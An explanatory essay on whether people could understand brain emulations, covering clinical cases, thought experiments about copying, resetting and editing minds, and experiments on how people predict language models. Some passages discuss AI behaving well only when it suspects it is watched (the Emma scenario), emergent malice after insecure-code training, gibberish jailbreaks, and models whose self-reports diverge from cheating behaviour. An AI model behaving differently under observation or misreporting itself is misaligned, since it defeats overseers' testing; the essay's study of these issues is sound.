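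This is worse in real neurons because they balance excitation against inhibition. If 1,000 inputs excite a neuron and 900 inhibit it, the net excitation is 100. Independent errors of 20 per cent in the inputs would typically shift that net figure by about 9. If all the exciting inputs were 20 per cent too strong, the net excitation would rise to 300.

Missing some scattered neurons or misjudging many individual synapses might therefore do little harm. Getting the value for a whole type of receptor wrong would be far more serious, and it would be easy to do, because a program might store that value once and use it at billions of synapses. Existing models of worms and flies are weakest here, since most ignore the chemicals that neurons release outside synapses. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT doctoral student Davy Deng proposes adding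 the chemical signature of each connection to the wiring diagram.

This rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. Molaison's case shows that losing a small structure can be disastrous, and living brains partly adjust to widespread chemical changes, which is one reason people develop tolerance to drugs. Patients with one hemisphere also depended on years of learning and rewiring. An emulation with frozen connections could not learn or rewire itself, so it might cope with missing tissue much less well than they did.

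### Too little to see, hear or do

Even a perfect copy of a brain might behave strangely if it had nothing to perceive. In 1951 psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began studying how people respond to having very little to see, hear or touch. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, they paid students $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. Translucent goggles let the students see only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets worn over gloves dulled their sense of touch. Nobody lasted longer than six days, according to *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron*, a history of related research.

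William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott reported in 1954 that the students had trouble concentrating and that many hallucinated. All 14 students asked about this had seen at least dots, lines or simple patterns. Three had seen whole scenes, including a procession of squirrels carrying sacks across a snowfield.

Other laboratories had mixed results. Lawes, in *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, divided the published experiments into two groups, only one of which had found marked disturbances. Suggestion may explain part of the difference. Orne and Scheibe (1964) left 20 men alone for four hours, one at a time, in an ordinary lit room. Half had first signed an alarming release form, seen a tray of emergency drugs and learned that they could press a "panic button" to get out. These men reported more odd experiences than the others and did worse on most of the tests, although they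 had been deprived only of company.

Their experiment shows that expectation can produce some of these effects, but not that it produced all of them. In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014) put the same 36 people in a secluded office and in a place without light or sound. Distorted perceptions became slightly more common in the office and more common still in the dark, especially among people already prone to hallucinations. Some of these reports may be unreliable, because people with vivid fantasies sometimes agree that they had an odd experience when they hadn't. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* discusses this problem.

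Prisoners in solitary confinement can see and hear, but they have little to do and hardly anyone to talk to. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 isolated prisoners in Massachusetts, many of whom reported panic, confusion or hallucinations. They were suing the prison, which gave them a reason to emphasise the harm. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed 247 men in Colorado prisons for a year and reported in 2010 that isolated prisoners did not, on average, deteriorate more than the rest. Critics replied that some of the comparison group had been in isolation too, and that prisoners may hide their symptoms on questionnaires.

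Records of behaviour suggest more harm. Fatos Kaba and colleagues found in 2014 that only 7.3 per cent of stays in New York City's jails included solitary confinement, but these stays accounted for 53.3 per cent of acts of self-harm. Some of this difference must be due to who gets sent to solitary, though a large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for serious mental illness and length of stay. Some prisoners also hurt themselves to be moved, which is desperate but quite easy to understand.

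If the friend's emulation became confused after a week with no one to talk to, her family might conclude that the copy was bad, even though she would have become confused too. The remedy would be to give it company and something to look at. But none of these people had lost their bodies. The McGill students could still feel hungry, breathe and turn over in bed, so their experiences are weak evidence of how an emulation would react if it received no signals from a body.

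### Missing limbs and lost movement

Most people who lose an arm or leg continue to feel it, and many feel pain in it. Ronald Melzack and colleagues reported in 1997 that phantom limbs occurred in about a fifth of people born without a limb and half of those who had lost one before age six. The brain can evidently produce the feeling of a body part without signals from that part, sometimes even if the brain has never received any. An emulated adult without a simulated body would therefore probably feel that it had one, and might feel pain in it.

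A fairly crude body might help with this. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran placed a mirror so that patients saw the reflection of their remaining hand where the missing one should have been. Some who had felt their phantom hand painfully clenched could open it by watching the reflection.

Phantom limbs are surprising, but other people can still understand the amputees who feel them. The American doctor Silas Weir Mitchell described them in 1866 in an anonymous short story, which some readers thought was true. Once people accept that an amputee feels an itch in his missing foot, they can easily see why he reaches down to scratch it.

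Patients with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, are awake and can think but can't speak or move, though most can blink and look up and down. José León-Carrión and colleagues reported in 2002 that, among 44 such patients, diagnosis took an average of 78 days. In 55 per cent of cases, a relative was the first to notice that the patient was conscious, and in only 23 per cent was it a doctor. Relatives presumably spent more time at the bedside and may also have been readier to see a blink as an answer.

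In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Of the 65 patients whose answers about well-being were usable, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. The true proportion of happy patients may well be lower, because only 91 of the 168 people who received the questionnaire responded, patients needed help to fill it in, and those in despair may have been least likely to take part. Still, 47 is far more than most observers would have predicted, because healthy people tend to imagine life with the syndrome as unbearable.

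Observers probably misjudge paralysis because they imagine the first week instead of the tenth year. They would probably make the same mistake about an emulation without a normal body, so asking it would be a better guide than imagining being it. The McGovern Institute also quotes the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper, who doubts that she would be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts". The French survey suggests that people can live contentedly without movement, but it can't show that they could do so without sensation, since most locked-in patients can still feel their bodies.

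### Where everyday understanding failed

Amputees, locked-in patients and isolated prisoners mostly made sense to people who knew what had happened to them, because their circumstances were strange but their wants were familiar. Most of the patients with one hemisphere who could talk also made sense to others, who had to learn what each patient found difficult. People could explain each of the gamblers' lies and bets in everyday terms, but not the new craving. Everyday explanations failed most completely with the encephalitis patients, because no combination of beliefs and wants explains why someone stares at the ceiling, grimaces and repeats whatever she hears.

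Observers often didn't realise that their usual way of understanding people had failed, because they could think of an ordinary explanation. *Everyone Thought She Was Crazy* (Martinez, Perez Acosta and Cormie, 2022) describes a 28-year-old woman whom a psychiatric ward had discharged without a definite diagnosis. Most of the staff at the next hospital also assumed that she was having a psychotic episode, until tests found anti-NMDA receptor antibodies. In *Anti-NMDA Receptor Encephalitis with Predominant Psychiatric Symptomatology and Diagnostic Dilemmas*, a 2026 case report, doctors first suspected that cannabis had caused a patient's psychosis, because the patient had tested positive for it. They changed their minds after antipsychotic drugs failed and the patient developed a fever.

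Such mistakes delay care. Patients with mainly psychiatric symptoms reach hospital after a median of 14 days, compared with two days for those whose illness starts with something like a seizure, according to *Current Progress on Assessing the Prognosis for Anti-N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor (NMDAR) Encephalitis*. Similarly, people would notice immediately if an emulation crashed, but if it became suspicious of its colleagues, it might argue with them for weeks before anyone checked it for a fault.

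The medical explanation succeeded because doctors could use it to treat patients. They could remove a tumour that had set off the immune reaction, or suppress the antibodies, and expect the patient to improve. As patients recovered, their families could understand them in the ordinary way again, though perhaps with some adjustment. Of the 75 who did well in the 2008 study, 64 had left hospital with problems such as impulsiveness or poor planning.

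The first people to meet a faulty emulation would be in a worse position than these doctors, closer to that of the doctors who treated one patient before anyone had discovered the disease. Dalmau and colleagues' 2011 review reports that those doctors withdrew life support after three months because they thought the symptoms were irreversible. Tests on stored samples later showed that the patient had the antibodies and an ovarian tumour, a combination that often responds to treatment.

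### "Effectively drunk or insane"

The 2026 memo on emulation and the transition to AI says it is "quite possible" that uploading a person would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". The evidence from drugs and antibodies supports this possibility, since small molecular changes can have both effects. It does not show how likely the outcome is, because clinical studies describe people whose chemistry has changed enough to make them ill and leave out the far larger number with minor variations who never see a doctor.

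The memo also cites a common genetic variant affecting COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, as evidence that small molecular differences matter. Hundreds of millions of people have each version, and nobody considers either group insane. If a modelling error stayed within the range of normal human variation, the emulation might simply have a different temperament. Strangers would understand it as well as they understand anyone, though its old friends would notice the change.

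"Drunk" and "insane" emulations would also differ greatly in how well people could understand them. People know from experience that drunks overestimate how well they can drive and repeat themselves. An emulation that was permanently a little drunk would do its job badly, but people would understand its behavior. One with a severe error in its receptors might have seizures or stop responding, like the sickest encephalitis patients, but its makers would at least know that something was wrong. The gamblers are a more worrying precedent, because they are sober and articulate, and can give a reason for everything they do.

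A software error in an emulation need not resemble any disease, so all these comparisons apply only if emulations go wrong in the ways people do. Doctors know about the faults that living bodies can develop and survive long enough to be examined, but a program could have others. A damaged file might corrupt synapses according to where the computer had stored them, so that the emulation lost the word for "spoon", its fear of dogs and part of its sense of balance all at once. A timing error could make one hemisphere run slightly behind the other. Families have no experience of living with someone in these conditions, and textbooks don't describe them.

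Software errors may also be easier to fix. The encephalitis patients typically took two or three months to show the first signs of improvement, whereas engineers who found a wrong value could correct it and restart the emulation from a saved state the same day. They would first have to notice the error, and for an emulation like the gamblers, they would probably need help from someone who had known the original person well enough to be sure that she hated casinos.

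## Thought experiments about minds that can be copied, sped up and edited

If the friend's emulation matched her brain in everything that affects behaviour, people would misread it as often as they misread her. Any extra mistakes would have to come from its circumstances or from what its owners did to it after the scan. They could run it faster than a living brain, make a thousand copies of it, restore it to an earlier state, or change how it thinks. No human has lived through any of these, so writers have had to imagine the results.

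If a thought experiment describes a coherent scenario in which a perfect copy of a brain becomes baffling, it shows that perfect copying doesn't guarantee understanding, even if the scenario never happens. We can't learn from it how likely the scenario is or how often observers would be wrong about the copy, because the writer chose the details and nobody can check a prediction about an invented person.

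Observers can usually correct mistakes about an emulation's inputs, such as its beliefs, more easily than mistakes about its way of thinking, so it matters which of these each change affects.

### Speed

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the typical emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a person. The 2026 memo that warned of "drunk or insane" emulations puts the limit on current hardware at about five times human speed. While a person spent an hour at lunch, an emulation would live through about six weeks at Hanson's speed, and at most about five hours at the memo's.

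| For the person | For an emulation at 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A two-second pause | 10 seconds | 33 minutes |
| An hour's lunch | 5 hours | 6 weeks |
| An eight-hour night | 40 hours | 333 days |
| A week between phone calls | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| Two years | 10 years | 2,000 years |

Hanson argues in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that a brain's many cells work in parallel, and that each cell's signals change far more slowly than an electronic circuit's. He concludes that engineers could make an emulation think twice as fast for about twice the cost, up to perhaps a million times human speed. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes a passage from Bostrom's book that says neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

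The memo's lower figure comes from the time today's graphics processors need to update neurons and exchange results. An accurate model has to update its neurons every 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can begin the next. At N times human speed, each step can last only 100/N microseconds. The memo estimates that one emulation would fill the memory of about 20,000 processors, each of which would need about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for exchanging results. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the updates.

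Both estimates could be right, since Hanson is considering machines that engineers design specially for emulation, within roughly a century. In that case, the first emulations would belong in the middle column, where ordinary experience still helps somewhat. For example, many people have a relative abroad who calls every five weeks, and they can still understand that relative.

Running an emulation faster changes only its inputs. If its surroundings speed up too, it has the same thoughts in the same order, and it could slow down to talk to someone. But at 1,000 times human speed, it would live 19 years between a friend's weekly calls, and the friend couldn't hear about all of that in an evening.

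Some familiar signs of honesty would also stop working. People tend to trust a quick answer because the speaker has had no time to invent one, but a sped-up emulation that paused for two seconds could have spent what felt to it like half an hour on its reply. People already detect lies only slightly better than chance.

A fast emulation with only humans to talk to would spend most of its life waiting for them, and might suffer as isolated prisoners do. Hanson expects emulations to live among others of similar speed instead, with each speed developing its own culture. That would be better for the emulations but would make them harder for humans to follow. The whole era he describes might last only a year or two by the calendar but seem like several millennia to the emulations, so a person who stopped paying attention for two years could miss about as much change as there has been since Roman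 times.

A very long life might also affect how an emulation thinks. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so that emulations have to retire after a few centuries of their own time, which is a few months of ours. This is a guess, because no human has lived that long.

### A thousand copies of one person

Hardware would also limit copying at first. By the memo's figures, running a thousand copies of the friend at once would take 20 million processors, about half the world supply it forecasts for the end of 2026. If someone found the processors and offered every copy the job in another city, small random differences in their brain activity might lead 900 to refuse and 100 to accept. "She turned down the job" would then be only partly true, but an old friend who had put the chance of a refusal at 90 per cent would have understood her very well.

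Copies of an emulation have identical minds at the moment of copying. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests using this to find out which emulations to trust. Testers could put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software, and apply what they learned to the rest. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2016), imagines a crueller version in which an employer gives a few dozen copies "life-or-death incentives to excel", sees what they can achieve, and threatens the others with horrible pain if they achieve less. Nobody can learn this much about a living person, so in this respect a copied emulation could be easier to predict than any human.

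This knowledge would gradually go out of date as the copies had different experiences. Their recent memories would differ immediately, but their tempers and memories of childhood might stay alike for years. If the friend was 40 when she was scanned, two copies that had each lived another year would still share about 98 per cent of their past. After 40 years apart, they would share only half. Copies running at five times human speed would reach that point in eight calendar years, and copies running at 1,000 times in about a fortnight. The share is only a rough guide to how alike they are, since one terrible year can change someone more than ten quiet ones.

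Copies would also make the same mistakes. Suppose one person in ten falls for a certain fraudulent email. If a thousand different people received it, about a hundred would fall for it, but if a thousand newly made copies of one person received it in the same circumstances, probably either nearly all or hardly any would. A second copy checking the first one's work might catch a slip of attention, but not a false belief that both had before the copying.

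Copying complicates Hanson's use of social science. Predictions about large populations work partly because individual oddities cancel out, but Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of only about a thousand people. One person's blind spot could then be shared by a large part of the workforce.

### Copies that act together

Shulman mainly worries that copies might form what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He argues that competition would favour such groups. Their owners could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's work, delete it and start a fresh copy. Emulations that accepted this would get more done than emulations that tried to escape deletion. If competition had already pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid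 everyone else for that hardware.

He imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. People would expect almost any government to hold back. A superorganism might still attack, because it could soon replace the dead with copies, so the loss would be no worse than its everyday deletions. Observers who relied on the fear of death to deter it would make a catastrophic mistake.

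However, the members of a superorganism need not think in an alien way. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. He adds that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Hanson expects an emulation that is about to end a short-lived copy to ask whether it wants to remember the afternoon, not whether it should die. An observer who knew that an emulation believed it would survive through other copies could again predict its choices, so it is mainly an unfamiliar belief that makes the emulation hard to understand. The difficulty would extend beyond this belief if the superorganism trained its members to be more willing to die, as Shulman thinks it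 would.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that copies would stay so united. He argues that copies in different jobs would adapt to those jobs, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An owner who kept restoring a single version would lose these improvements, while one who let copies develop would have to keep checking whether their values had changed. Hanson adds that even people with identical values can coordinate badly, and that contracts and property rights would achieve most of what Shulman wants from superorganisms.

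Hanson expects looser groups, which he calls clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person. The law would hold a clan responsible for what its members did, so it would have reason to keep them in order. The biggest clans would be so familiar that everyone would know each by a single name, such as "John". Anyone hiring a John could look up how millions of other Johns had behaved, and so would know far more about him than most employers know about a new recruit.

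Shulman and Hanson both start from human minds that anyone can copy cheaply, but Shulman arrives at armies that don't mind dying and Hanson at something like large, well-run families. Assuming a perfect copy doesn't settle which is more likely, because that depends on how quickly copies diverge and how much it costs to keep them alike, and nobody has measured either.

### Resetting, and the case of Emma

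When an emulation's owners reset it to an earlier state, only they remember what happened since. A manager could make the same request in forty different ways, resetting the emulation each time, and keep the wording that worked best. In this narrow sense, an emulation that started every day from the same saved state would be more predictable than any person.

An emulation that had been reset would be much harder to have a relationship with. If a friend's emulation quarrelled with her brother on Monday and its owners reset it that night to its state before the quarrel, it could not forgive him on Tuesday, because it would not know they had quarrelled. Resetting changes what the emulation knows but not how it thinks, so people who knew about the reset could allow for it.

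Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's scenario, shows how far owners might take this. OpenMind, the company that made her, finds that she does many kinds of office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday, so it puts her in that state. It also regularly tricks her into thinking she has escaped, then gives her what look like chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again.

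These tests would be informative only if Emma didn't suspect them. Bradley and Saad point out that she could behave well to win her release. People often judge someone's character by what they do when they think nobody is watching, but an emulation might never be sure that nobody is. Hanson expects emulations in any unusual situation to suspect a simulation and to be especially loyal because of it. That would improve their behavior but make their character harder to judge. An emulation that refused a bribe might be honest or merely careful, and its owners would find out which only when it was confident that the offer was real.

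The friend's family could tell when a reset had taken something away. Nobody could do this for Emma, who isn't a copy of any one person and has no old friends. Her past is also partly a product of the testing. OpenMind adjusts the history she has learned from until she deeply holds the values it wants and they feel authentic to her. A stranger who asked about her past might get a sincere answer that explained her values, and still not learn that her makers had arranged that past to instill them.

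### How many changes before people lose track

Editing can directly change how an emulation thinks, while speed, copying and resetting mostly don't. When OpenMind's staff dislike one of Emma's habits of thought, software alters her until the habit is gone, for instance by making her anxious whenever the thought occurs. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. People might rightly say that Emma does tax returns because she enjoys them. But people who care deeply about something can usually discuss whether they should care about it, and Emma would avoid the subject.

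Editing an emulation's beliefs breaks the usual link between what someone believes and what they have seen. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the example of an upload that ends its distress about its friends' deaths by making itself believe that they are still alive. If it bought them birthday presents, anyone who knew about the delusion could explain why, but they would be wrong to expect a visit to the graves to change its mind.

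Sotala also notes that people misjudge even minds very like their own. For example, when calm, they overestimate the self-control they will have when angry or excited. If a change of mood is enough to make people misjudge themselves, even a small edit to an emulation could make them misjudge it.

There is no known number of edits after which human intuitions stop applying, but small risks would add up. Suppose that each edit has a 1 per cent chance of upsetting an expectation, such as that the emulation keeps its promises. The expectation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten independent edits, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 (0.99 to the power of 100). The 1 per cent figure is invented, and owners who tested for broken promises would discard many of the bad edits. They would be less likely to notice damage to expectations they hadn't thought to test.

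The kind of edit matters more than the number of edits. An emulation with a thousand small changes, of the kind that already distinguish one person from another, might still be an ordinary person, but one that had lost only its sense of guilt would not. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity would limit edits to modest "tweaks". These might weaken an emulation's interest in art, sex or raising children, but would be unlikely to remove a major human capacity. He expects the features that support social life to be among the last to disappear, because so much else depends on them. If he is right, people would still be able to talk with emulations after they had stopped understanding what emulations wanted.

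Shulman expects most experimental changes to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but thinks owners could delete the failures and keep the few that worked better. Competition might then force everyone to adopt changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes a later stage in which minds outsource so much of their thinking that they become less distinct as individuals. Knowing one personally would then be of little use.

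Observers could learn about each change if the changes came slowly enough. Sotala warns that if minds are easy to modify, they may change faster than humans can keep up with. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed that edited itself once in every month it experienced would make 100 edits in about three days.

### Whether selection would leave anyone familiar

Hanson responds to fears that emulations would be strange by arguing that people have changed their way of life this much before. In his book's *Introduction*, he describes foragers who lived in bands of 20 to 50 and had rules against bragging and hoarding meat, farmers who kept slaves and prized bravery in war, and modern people who take orders at work that most farmers would have refused. Each group would find the others' habits shocking, but he thinks these habits came mostly from adapting to new situations. He expects emulations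 to "think and feel like humans" and to seem no stranger to us than we would seem to our ancestors.

Customs this different can still make sense to someone who learns the circumstances, but every forager and farmer had one body and died once. Historians have also had centuries to work out why farmers behaved as they did.

In his earlier post for Econlib, Caplan objects by taking Hanson's own prediction of heavy selection further. He asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint and have hardly any personal life.

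Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan also criticises him for exaggerating how much people have changed, which seems to conflict with Caplan's other complaint. The two complaints are compatible, because human nature could have stayed much the same for thousands of years and still include a few very unusual people for employers to pick. Hanson's better reply, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, is that he read up on the economics of slavery and found no reason to expect emulations so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

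Even Hanson's own version involves extreme selection, since a thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million. If employers chose the top thousand by a single score that followed a bell curve, all of them would be more than five standard deviations above average. Experiments on how well people understand one another have presumably included almost nobody like that.

Such people would still be human, and their families and old friends could make sense of them. Choosing whom to copy changes which emulations the rest of us would meet, but not the inputs or thinking of any one emulation. The greater risk comes from combining selection with editing, as in Shulman's proposal to test thousands or millions of copies, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the others. Breeders turned wolves into lapdogs by choosing among natural variations, and an emulation's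 owners could create new variations far more quickly.

The thought experiments began with a perfect copy of a woman whose friends already understood her. An employer would have little reason to copy her, because she had turned down a well-paid job to stay near her father.

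## How people judge artificial minds: experiments and surveys

Language models talk like people but are not copies of human brains. Psychologists can therefore use them to study what happens when people apply their everyday understanding of one another to human-sounding behaviour with a different origin. The results are evidence about the observers, not about how an emulation would behave. An intuition that fails on a language model may still work on an emulation, because people developed it by dealing with other humans.

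### Guessing what a model can do

If someone can solve a hard equation, most of us assume they can also add up a bill. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested how well such inferences work for language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

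For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed regular patterns, and the researchers trained a small language model to predict them. They used its predictions to estimate what people would expect of eight larger models, then compared those expectations with the models' actual answers.

GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, matched people's expectations best for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong. It matched them worst for a user who needed to be 99 per cent sure. The researchers suggest that large models give people false confidence, but in the second case GPT-4 scored only slightly below the best model, 0.379 against 0.392. In one example of failure, a model correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then got an almost identical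 question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison with humans, using chemistry and logic questions. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. They presumably reasoned the same way about both, so their sense of which abilities go together fitted people better than it fitted language models. A faithful emulation should have a human pattern of abilities. However, the human answers came from only 15 people.

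People also tend to expect the problems that humans find hard to be hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people, who got 67 per cent right, and to ChatGPT, which got 82 per cent right. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Other participants then predicted whether either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem. For each percentage point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of success by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. They evidently knew that ChatGPT was different, but they still adjusted for human difficulty about half as much as they did for a person, when they should not have adjusted at all.

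A human-like appearance made this worse. In another of their experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should do a problem and saw whether it succeeded. The AI was better on the problems people found hard and worse on the easy ones, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did. A crude emulation with a familiar face and voice could likewise mislead people about whatever its builders had failed to copy.

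Such expectations may also persist. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Guessing what a model will choose

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) examines how people judge an AI's preferences rather than its abilities. In the study, 300 Americans made nine decisions about small sums of money and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user. A separate group of 300 made the same decisions and predicted the average choice of the other people in their group. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

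| Decision | First group's choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Second group's choice | Their prediction for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| Tokens bet at poor odds, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 31 | 33 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

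People predicted one another's average choices well and GPT-4o's badly. The researchers measured the second error with

r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

where P is the average prediction, Y is GPT-4o's average choice and X is the average human choice. If people predicted GPT-4o perfectly, r would be 1, and if they expected it to choose exactly as humans do, r would be 0. In the nine decisions it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

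Participants also expected others to be like themselves. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. Someone in the second group who did the same predicted that other people would give about 5.5 more. Averaged over all the decisions, people projected their own choices onto GPT-4o 87 per cent as strongly as onto humans. Simulation theory would predict this projection. Using one's own mind as a model worked for humans because the average participant resembles the average person. It should work equally well for emulations that choose as people do, but it would be as wrong about an emulation of someone unusually generous as about that person.

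He and colleagues found no evidence that frequent AI users predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately, which is discouraging for the idea that people will soon learn a new theory of mind for machines. But the participants got no feedback during the experiment, and GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first. It is also a 2024 model, and its successors may choose differently.

Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people think they understand a person's decisions better than an algorithm's, even when both are equally opaque to them. They seem to assume that another person decides as they would, and mistake this assumption for knowledge of how that person decided. Someone who thought of an emulation as human would probably make the same mistake about it, which is another reason people may be overconfident about emulations.

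### Asking the model

Asking questions was by far the best way for people to predict their romantic partners' opinions, but it works much less well on language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' self-reports with their behavior in nine sets of tests, including tests of flattery and cheating. The average correlation was 0.04, close to none. Predictions based on how other models behaved in the same tests were much better, with a correlation of 0.53. The models' task was harder than the couples', however, because it required predicting one's own behavior rather than just repeating an opinion.

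Explanations can make people more confident in their predictions of an AI's behaviour without making those predictions much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. An emulation's explanations might be no better, since people also misreport why they act, but listeners would be more familiar with the kinds of excuses it gave.

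### When human psychology does predict a model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, think it is often productive to reason about AI assistants as if they were people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they base this on how developers train the assistants. A network first learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires it to model the people and characters in it. Developers then train it further to play one character, the helpful Assistant whom users talk to. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but think it is reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

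Their most striking evidence concerns how models change during training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, its answers also began to express a wish to harm people, though the training examples contained nothing of the kind. This didn't happen when they used the same code but changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code. The difference makes sense if one considers what sort of person would write the code in each case. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. Similarly, a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act.

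Models also do things that no person would. One that is good at advanced mathematics may rank 9.11 above 9.9, and a string of near-gibberish can make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the network's limitations rather than the Assistant's character, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and most other behaviour is attributed to the network's limitations.

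In a test whose result is harder to explain away, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin and then ask for either a harmless probability calculation (heads) or a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the model typically gave both outcomes about equal odds before its training as an assistant, but afterwards favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. So the Assistant's preferences, or something like them, affected what the model wrote as the user.

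Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They think the theory could become less useful, though they did not find that it did during 2025, when developers greatly increased this later stage of training. They work for the company that makes Claude. They argue mostly from examples, which can't show how often a user who treated Claude as a person would be right.

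*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's stated probability estimates to infer what it believes, then predicts its decisions from that belief. A single inferred belief accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses of highly capable models, and much less for weaker ones. This is good evidence that Dennett's intentional stance works on the more capable models. However, a statistical program made these predictions, and people might not do as well.

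Language models can also share human weaknesses. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares 142 people with 46 language models on problems about cause and effect. Trivial changes in wording often made both people and models fail, and they tended to fail on the same kinds of problem. But *CogGym* (2026) collects cases in which leading models disagree with a clear human consensus. In one, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 belonged with them. Only two of 11 people thought it likely, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten attempts, because all the numbers are odd. *CogGym* selected these cases for being extreme, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

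Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to have human-like intentions but not always human-like abilities. The experiments on mathematics problems fit this view, but the decisions about money fit it less well. GPT-4o gave away half the tokens but hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and few people would have guessed that one character would do both.

### A model trained to choose as people do

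In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues described a language model of the same name, trained to predict human choices. They made it by training an existing model, Llama, on records of psychological experiments written out in ordinary language. The published version of the paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), describes data from 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

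The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of its training. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This means that Centaur gave people's choices a probability of roughly 64 per cent, and the others gave them 56 or 57 per cent. Centaur also worked on some experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

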